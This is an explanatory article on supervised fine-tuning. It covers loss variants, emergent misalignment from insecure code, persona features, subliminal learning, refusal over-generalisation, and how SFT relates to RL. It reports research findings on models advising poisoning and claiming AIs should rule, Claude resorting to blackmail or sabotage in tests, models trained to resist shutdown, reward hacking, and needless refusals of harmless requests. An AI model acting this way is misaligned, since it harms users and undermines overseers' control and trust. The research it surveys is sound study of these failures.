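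SFT is equivalent to RL with a reward that is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one. For that answer, the reward is 1 divided by the model's probability of giving it, so it grows without limit as the answer becomes less likely. Multiplying the gradient by the probability cancels the denominator. For a token with probability $p$, the push on its logit changes from $1 - p$ to $p(1 - p)$. At $p = 0.50$ this halves the push, from 0.50 to 0.25. At $p = 0.01$ it cuts the push a hundredfold, from 0.99 to about 0.01.

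Xie and colleagues had objected that this weakens the lesson where the model lacks knowledge, and Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, provide numbers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 10,000 medical exam questions and averaged its accuracy on three medical tests:

| Tokens used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.4% |
| All, with equal weight | 33.4% |
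| The half the model finds most likely | 27.3% |
| The half the model finds least likely | 33.8% |

Most of what was worth learning here was evidently in the tokens that DFT would play down.

Wang and colleagues also found that DFT's weights reinforce themselves. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it more likely and increases its weight further, while the weights of unlikely tokens shrink toward zero. To prevent this, they take the weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. This version reached 35.8% in the medical experiment. On mathematics, the same change raised the share of problems that a Qwen2.5 model solved within 16 attempts by 14.8 points, which suggests that the model kept more variety in its answers. This version still gives little weight to unfamiliar material, so they developed a second one that selects tokens partly by how they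 rank among the alternatives.

### Staying close to the original

A more direct fix is to penalise the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues used such a penalty to stop new facts from disturbing old ones, and LoRA has a similar but looser effect because it restricts how the weights can change. If the penalty is the cross-entropy against the original model's probabilities and has the same weight as the SFT loss, the best distribution for the shirt question is halfway between the demonstration and the original: 0.60 for "cold", 0.25 for "cool" and 0.15 for "hot". "Cool" remains 1.67 times as likely as "hot" however long training lasts, so the model keeps what it had learned about the alternatives.

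It also keeps recommending hot water 15% of the time. The penalty preserves the original model's mistakes as well as its knowledge, and it makes the new lesson harder to learn. When Lin and colleagues added such penalties to SFT on bare answers, the models handled renamed commands better, though not as well as with varied prompts. Scores on the original task and on harder puzzles sometimes fell a little.

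### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Self-distillation tries to get the benefits of the model's own answers when the only data are somebody else's demonstrations. In the form that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, it is on-policy distillation with the same model as both student and teacher. Only the teacher has the demonstration, $d$, in its prompt:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, d)\big)$$

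After reading an example that recommends cold water, the teacher might give "cold" a probability of 0.60, "cool" 0.36 and "hot" 0.04. The student's penalty would then be −1.10 for "cold", 0.33 for "cool" and 2.01 for "hot", so training would discourage hot water much more than cool, the opposite of what ordinary SFT does. The additional information comes from the model's own knowledge of laundry, which the example leads it to apply. Because the teacher is the same model, its answers also stay close to what the student would write anyway, and judging by the evidence on forgetting, this should protect other abilities. Tang and colleagues' parent models could use an answer in the prompt without losing their general abilities, which is encouraging.

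The method is more complicated than SFT. The model has to generate answers throughout training, and a second pass has to score them with the demonstration in view. The method also relies on the model being able to learn from an example in its prompt. A weak model may copy or misinterpret the example, which makes it a poor teacher. A teacher that has already seen the solution to a hard problem may also skip reasoning that a student without the solution would need. And if the model has wrongly learned that hot water is harmless, an example that mentions only cold water doesn't help the teacher correct that error.

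## What do models learn from demonstrations that nobody meant to teach?

A demonstration shows an answer but rarely the reason for it. For example, advice to rinse a wine stain on a shirt in cold water fits the rule "use cold water on wine". It also fits "use cold water on every stain", which is poor advice for grease, and "recommend cold water when the question mentions a shirt", which leaves out tablecloths. A model following any of these rules gives the demonstrated answer a high probability, so the SFT loss can't distinguish between the rules. The model may therefore learn a broader or narrower lesson than its developers intended.

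### Lessons that are too broad

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, began studying models that write insecure code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they assembled 6,000 examples in which a user asks for some code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that neither of them mentions. After SFT on this data, GPT-4o gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AIs should rule the world, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

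After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. It had almost never done so before. The lower figure is the better estimate, because the researchers afterwards chose the eight questions because they had brought out interesting behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less, and GPT-4o mini was affected only when a question asked for code. The amount of data also mattered. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports little misalignment in models trained on only 500 different examples.

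Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since this second dataset contained exactly the same answers as the original, practice at writing flawed code can't be the whole cause of the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that an undisclosed flaw implies a writer who means harm, whereas a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it.

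In later studies, the classroom framing did not always prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the classroom data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with similar remarks about preparing a class, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the framing gave no protection in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. The classroom versions gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, and the ordinary insecure versions 1.8% to 5.2%.

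Many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Another model graded their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the models scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, for the five models with a significant difference in at least one run.

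| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Misalignment also appeared late in training. In the last saved version before it appeared, the models had already learned, on average, 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early usually avoids the problem. However, they trained for only a single pass over 5,400 examples, and developers often train for longer.

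### A character in the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o to find out why training on flawed code can lead a model to give advice about antifreeze. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active on some recognisable kind of text. They fine-tuned copies of the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, all of which caused broad misalignment. They then checked which of 2.1 million features had become more active.

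The researchers called one feature that stood out the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including villains. A villain is much more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous advice about brakes. Strengthening the villain character therefore raises the probability of thousands of demonstrated answers at once, which lowers the loss, but it also brings out the villain's other habits.

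Nadaf tested whether this structure exists before the harmful training. He had the original model read identical responses, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing this difference from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the difference matters for misalignment, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method can't yet block one without blocking the other.

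All of these datasets are extreme, since every answer in them is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment became visible only once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Human-written data rarely caused it. A normal SFT dataset with a few careless answers is therefore unlikely to misalign an assistant. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code also nearly removed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the pages did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did.

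A model that does well on standard tests may still give misaligned answers in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat data. On the usual test questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers laid out like code, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The model had learned to give misaligned answers mainly in contexts that the standard test didn't include.

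### Explaining the behaviour in the prompt

The classroom control suggests a remedy, which is to give the model a reason for the bad answers during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate this with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system message "You always speak in Spanish." When the message was removed after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals, the habit the message hadn't accounted for.

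Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the demonstration is to the model. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary question, the SFT loss pushes its logit up by 0.99. If the system message has already raised the probability to 0.90, the push is only 0.10, so training changes little. For insecure code, they used the message "You are a malicious, evil assistant". By Schreiber and Goldstein's account, this lowered misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. A more specific message, which told the model that its code often contains a subtle error, also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the more strongly a message brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it protects afterwards, so a developer can choose among messages without a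 training run for each.

However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour could return under innocent system messages, including a request to be truthful. Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With the training message present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after SFT on its own deliberately false trivia answers, compared with 21.6% after SFT on another model's. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds that good habits can also come to depend on the message, and proposes using the message only on the mixed examples while training on a clean subset without it.

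### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person reading the demonstrations that cause emergent misalignment could see that something was wrong with them, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where reading the demonstrations wouldn't reveal the problem. In their design, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats, then asked to continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to express a fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues saw this "subliminal learning" reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

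Their effect required the teacher and student to share a starting model. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose the teacher is the student's starting model with its weights changed by a small amount $\Delta$. On any text, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

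$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The same holds on average for the cross-entropy loss on tokens sampled from the teacher. If the student starts from other weights, its derivatives are different and the guarantee is gone. (A teacher that got its trait from a prompt has unchanged weights, so the argument covers it only if the prompt acts like a small change to them.)

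Controls confirm that the effect depends on the teacher's trait, not on the numbers as such. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how far students' internal representations of images shifted toward the trait. The average shift was 5.44% with a teacher that had the trait and −0.08% with a neutral one. Some of the signal is as simple as how often the teacher starts a list with each number. When *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at those frequencies, small models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect.

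It is unclear how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it, in its title, to the adapters used in training, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its fine-tuning service uses them. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes another route, which depends on how models represent tokens. This route worked equally well between two separately pretrained models with the same tokenizer.

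For ordinary SFT, the main thing to check is whether the model that wrote the demonstrations and the model being trained share a starting model. Amazon's demonstrations came largely from other companies' models, which makes this kind of transfer less likely. SFT on answers from an RL-trained version of the same model generalised well in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but there the two models do share a starting model. Any quirk acquired during RL could therefore be passed on, even if every answer is correct.

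### Lessons that are too narrow

Refusals are the clearest example of a lesson that a model can learn too narrowly. The developer wants the model to decline harmful requests, but those in a training set also share wording and format. LIMA's 13 examples were certainly too few to separate these features from harm. A larger dataset can have the same problem.

A demonstration that refuses a request for help with a fake testimonial video also pairs refusal with "can you help me" and with making videos. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn such pairings by rewriting harmful training prompts to remove only the harm. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before training and 100% after SFT on refusals alone. It still refused 71.4% when the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers.

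After training that included about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, the model still needlessly refused 95.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones replaced the Alpaca examples, it refused 1.0%. The model evidently learned which requests to refuse better from these close contrasts than from a much larger number of general examples. However, the change also raised its compliance with harmful requests on one test from 1.4% to 8.0%.

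If every refusal begins with an apology, the model can predict those opening words from any cue that the harmful prompts share, whereas it has to use the content of the request to explain what is wrong with, say, counterfeiting money. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by fine-tuning base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, which they rewrote in several ways. They then measured how many harmful requests the models answered, and how many harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

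| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reasons | 40% | 2% | 52% | 0–1% |
| Reasons, then apology | 56% | 2–4% | 60% | 2–3% |
| Apology only | 46% | 2–3% | 55% | 1–5% |
| Reasons only | 65% | 2–6% | 76% | 4–6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 75% | 4–5% | 84% | 6–8% |

The ranges cover two sets of harmful requests. Moving the apology to the end helped, and dropping it helped more. Kim and Kim call the reasons-only models comparably safe. That is fair for most of the table, but Mistral went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering several in a hundred.

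Models can also learn to refuse too narrowly, so that they comply with some harmful requests. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful requests with and without an irrelevant instruction about the style of the answer. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the instruction. The styles with this effect were more common in the models' instruction-tuning data, where they had nearly always accompanied harmless requests. Fine-tuning on harmless examples in a single style made a Llama model less safe for requests in that style, and a small number of refusals in the same style restored most of the lost safety. Xiao and colleagues also cite Qi and others, who argue that safety training often acts mainly on the beginning of a response. Teacher forcing would help explain this, because a demonstration that refuses from its first word never shows the model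 how to stop partway through a harmful answer.

These datasets are ordinary, unlike the insecure code, and the largest developers have the same problem with theirs. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, and found behaviour such as rejecting true statements when a question had a certain format. They attribute it to assembling post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own accidental patterns. Training on preference data doesn't reliably fix this. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading cues in training data and found that neither SFT nor DPO, which uses preference data, was more robust on every task.

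### Demonstrations that give reasons

If a model learns the wrong lesson because the example answers leave out the reason for a behavior, the obvious remedy is to include it. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where that would serve its assigned goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misconduct fell to about 3%.

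A different dataset did as well with about 3 million tokens, a tenth as many. In this dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never practises the situations in the test. The model trained on it also did better on a broader check of its behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the intended lesson carried over. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

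de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to isolating it with a trivial habit. They trained a small Qwen3 model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it about other subjects:

| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
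| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The stated rule worked best, but a sentence unrelated to boxes had more than half as much effect, and the researchers can't explain why. By contrast, a meaningless sentence didn't help Alderete and colleagues' safety classifier at all. Experiments on reasons therefore need a control that replaces the reason with a filler sentence, and *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't report one.

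The reasons given in example answers can also teach behaviour that nobody should want. In another of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, training a model on answers that argued more explicitly for its own survival made it resist shutdown more strongly in new scenarios. Reasons written by GPT-4.1 instilled this habit more firmly than reasons the student model wrote itself, but they lowered its scores on a science exam more. On a larger model, mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated questions from the start recovered most of a similar loss and kept the intended behaviour. Adding them afterwards restored the scores but eroded the new behaviour.

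## Why does supervised fine-tuning come first, and can it be skipped?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally, so developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first to make the model's answers readable, easy to score and sometimes right. But in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model without SFT. Some developers now also return to SFT after RL.

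### What RL needs from the model

A scoring program has to find an answer before it can check it. In Rufus-Air's RL data, 83.5% of the reasoning prompts ask for the final answer in a box, and the program compares the box's contents with a short correct answer. A model that solves the problem but gives the result in the middle of a sentence may score zero. Chang and colleagues credit SFT with getting the model to use these formats consistently. When they began RL on programming, 98% to 100% of the model's answers already had the code in the required place, so they didn't need to penalise bad formatting.

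The model also has to succeed sometimes. Suppose the program samples 16 answers to each prompt. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are right. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one right answer is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, and the chance of a mixture of right and wrong answers is $1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one right answer | Both right and wrong answers |
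|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 81% |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 9 in 10 | over 99.9% | 81% |

With 32 prompts per training step, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would produce a right answer in about one step in 20. If SFT raises its success rate to one in ten, it would produce at least one right answer for about 26 of the 32 prompts in each step.

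*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in concluding from this kind of reasoning that the quality of SFT is the ceiling for RL. A good base model may succeed often enough without SFT, and developers can also choose easier problems. Chang and colleagues filtered their prompts for this reason. When their model tried a set of web-search questions eight times each, it never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%, so it would have learned nothing from nearly half.

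The SFT model's third role, as a reference for RL to stay near, has become less important. Chang and colleagues used no KL penalty in their first RL stage. They used a small one for web search, where the model's choices otherwise became too random, but it kept the model near its state at the start of that stage, not near the SFT model.

Several experiments show RL failing without enough SFT. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights was trained with RL, without SFT first, on tasks that required several rounds of tool use. Its reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there. When the model had SFT on the task first, its reward rose steadily. Qwen had already post-trained this "thinking" model, so even a finished assistant may need demonstrations of an unfamiliar task. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that RL on search tasks without SFT produced fewer valid answers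 and more that ran out of space. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), RL hardly converged without SFT. In one run, the reward rose while the success rate stayed low, because the model had found a way to get the reward without solving the task.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to skip SFT. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-weight base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. It used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The program rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags equally. DeepSeek left out SFT because it suspected that human solutions, which often omit the steps in which people check and reconsider their work, would restrict what the model tried.

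The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The starting score helps explain how the model could improve. If every training problem had been as hard for the base model as a typical AIME problem, about 93% of the groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer.

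R1-Zero was a poor assistant, though. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, lower than the base model's 58.6%. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant DeepSeek made from the same base model with SFT and RL, scored 86.1%. R1-Zero's rewards covered only correct answers and tags, so RL did not push the model to improve in other ways.

DeepSeek therefore added a short SFT stage when it trained the next model, R1. The company sampled R1-Zero's answers to thousands of prompts, kept those that were correct and readable, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them, and had people check the results. DeepSeek says its reasons were mainly about the product, since users preferred reasoning in the first person and in one language. R1 then went through RL, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and more RL.

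| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| R1 after the first SFT | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 66.1 |
| R1 after the first RL | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| R1 after the second SFT | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| R1 after the second RL | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

A few thousand demonstrations raised the AIME score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%. DeepSeek describes this score as a partial loss of reasoning compared with R1-Zero, which it attributes to the small dataset, but R1 didn't start from R1-Zero's weights. By the end of training, R1 was only slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and behind it on GPQA-Diamond. The longer pipeline mainly improved instruction following and chat.

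RL is harder to rely on in those areas, where the scores usually have to come from a reward model. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. DeepSeek relied on supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward.

SFT before RL may also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments that applied RL to models partway through pretraining. RL substantially improved reasoning even when applied fairly early in pretraining. RL alone could raise both the success rate on the first attempt and the share of problems solved within many attempts, whereas SFT followed by RL tended to concentrate the model on fewer answers.

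### Demonstrations in the pretraining data

R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but its base model had already trained on text much like demonstrations. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of worked reasoning, which the company thinks let the base model produce plausible attempts for RL to select from.

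Other developers now add such text deliberately. The software company JetBrains included SFT data in the last two of three pretraining phases for a coding model (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues pretrained a small mathematics model on a mixture in which 46% of the data was problems paired with solutions (*Limite 1B*, 2026).

The boundary is even less clear for ZAYA1-8B, a reasoning model from the company Zyphra (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*). A "midtraining" stage of 1.2 trillion tokens came between pretraining and SFT, and 86.1% of it was long worked reasoning. Such reasoning made up 75.0% of the SFT data, and another 9.8% was web, synthetic web and multilingual text. By content alone, midtraining looks more like SFT than the SFT stage does. The SFT stage used 660 billion tokens, about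 15 times as many as one pass through Rufus-Air's data. In it, the model learned the chat template, got better at following instructions and continued training on reasoning in longer texts. Four RL stages followed, starting with mathematics and puzzles and ending with chat.

### What each stage added to Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", and their results largely support this. They compared their model after SFT alone with GLM-4.5-Air, the assistant that the base model's developers had made from the same base using RL. The SFT model did better on four of five tests, including AIME 2025 (90.8% against 84.2%) and IFBench, a test of obeying explicit constraints (57.8% against 33.6%). It did worse on GPQA (68.2% against 73.9%).

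Seven RL stages followed. The table shows scores before and after each one on tests of the abilities it targeted.

| RL stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Following instructions | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
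| General tool use | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Programming with tools | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

RL did not measurably improve performance on competition mathematics. The small drop on AIME is within the noise, since repeated tests of the same model differed by 4.6 points. The largest gains from RL were in following several constraints at once, remembering instructions across a conversation, and writing. Some of the mathematical skill the model learned through SFT still came indirectly from RL, because DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL, wrote some of the demonstrations.

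The developers put the rewards that were hardest to cheat first and RLHF last, so that the model spent less time training against scores it could exploit. Training on instructions also gave larger gains after RL on reasoning than directly after SFT. But a later stage can undo an earlier gain, because every stage changes the same weights. The finished model, for example, was back at 65.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

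### SFT after RL

Prignano and colleagues also started with imitation when they trained Limite 1B, though they call that stage distillation. The model learned to match a teacher's token probabilities on 5.5 million of the teacher's solutions. DPO and two RL runs followed. By the end of the second run, the reward had stopped rising and the model was still weak in some areas of mathematics. The researchers believed that RL in their setting mostly reinforced what the model could already do, so they added two short SFT stages on solutions from larger models, some proofs, and the model's own solutions.

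SFT can help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts, while making any single attempt less reliable. To limit this, the researchers averaged the model's weights from before and after each SFT stage. They then started a final RL run from the averaged model, and the result scored 94.0% on AIME 2026 with only a billion weights. That score doesn't show how much the late SFT stages contributed, but those stages illustrate how demonstrations can also supply something new when RL runs out of successes to build on.

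### The best SFT score may be a poor start

If SFT is meant to prepare a model for RL, the best version to choose is the one that will perform best after RL. Developers often choose the one with the highest score after SFT, partly because different teams handle the two stages. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well that score predicts performance after RL, using hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights. In one set of Llama 3 runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Eight epochs of SFT gave better scores than two but worse results after RL. Training on the shortest examples raised scores faster during SFT than training on random ones, but led to a worse final model. For a Qwen3 model, SFT raised scores substantially, but SFT followed by RL gave results no better than RL on the base model,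 and sometimes worse.

Suppose one SFT model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. The first scores higher, but GRPO can't improve it because each group of 16 answers to the same problem is all right or all wrong. The second gives a mix of right and wrong answers on 99.7% of problems, which GRPO can learn from.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result: the share of problems a model solves within many attempts, and its loss on held-out demonstrations. The second finding is surprising because the InstructGPT and LIMA teams got better answers by continuing to train while that loss rose. Both findings can hold, because overconfidence may improve a model's typical answer but leaves RL with less variety in the answers it learns from.

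Changing the SFT loss can cause the same problem. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a loss that trained a small Qwen3 model only on tokens to which it already gave fairly high probability. This loss gave the best score after SFT and the worst after RL. Wang and colleagues found that DFT, which gives less weight to unlikely tokens, produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but the model gained less from RL.

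Zhang and colleagues blame the mismatch between the demonstrations and what the model writes for itself during RL. A demonstration may take a step that works only because its writer knows how to continue. If the model would continue differently, learning to take that step is of little use. Their method, PEAR, therefore weights the loss on each token by how plausible the model finds the *rest* of the demonstration. In its simplest token-level form, the weight is

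$$w_t = \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration. If the writer gave the last two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model gives them 0.3 and 0.4, the token before them counts for 0.12/0.72, or a sixth. Unlike in DFT, the token's own probability isn't in its weight, so the model can still learn an unlikely step if it would know how to go on. Over a long answer the product can become extremely large or small, so the researchers cap it.

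A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights solved 38.3% of a set of logic puzzles when it was trained with PEAR before RL, compared with 13.1% when it was trained with ordinary SFT before the same RL. This was among the largest gains, and none of the models had more than 8 billion weights.

The best amount of SFT before RL varies. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate screens. The model given one epoch of SFT started RL with lower rewards than those given more, up to five epochs, but finished with the highest. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), however, RL worked much better after 2,000 steps of SFT than after 1,000, and still worked well after further SFT. A model that lacks a task's component skills probably needs more demonstrations than one that only has to learn how to present its answers.

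### When "first stage" is still accurate

SFT is still normally the first stage of post-training for a general assistant, which has to handle many tasks that no program can score. It is also hard to avoid when the base model almost never succeeds at a task or can't produce answers in the required form. It is optional when a strong base model is learning to solve problems with checkable answers and its reasoning doesn't need to be readable. Even when SFT is the first stage of post-training, many base models have already imitated many worked answers before it begins, and developers may return to it whenever RL stops making progress.
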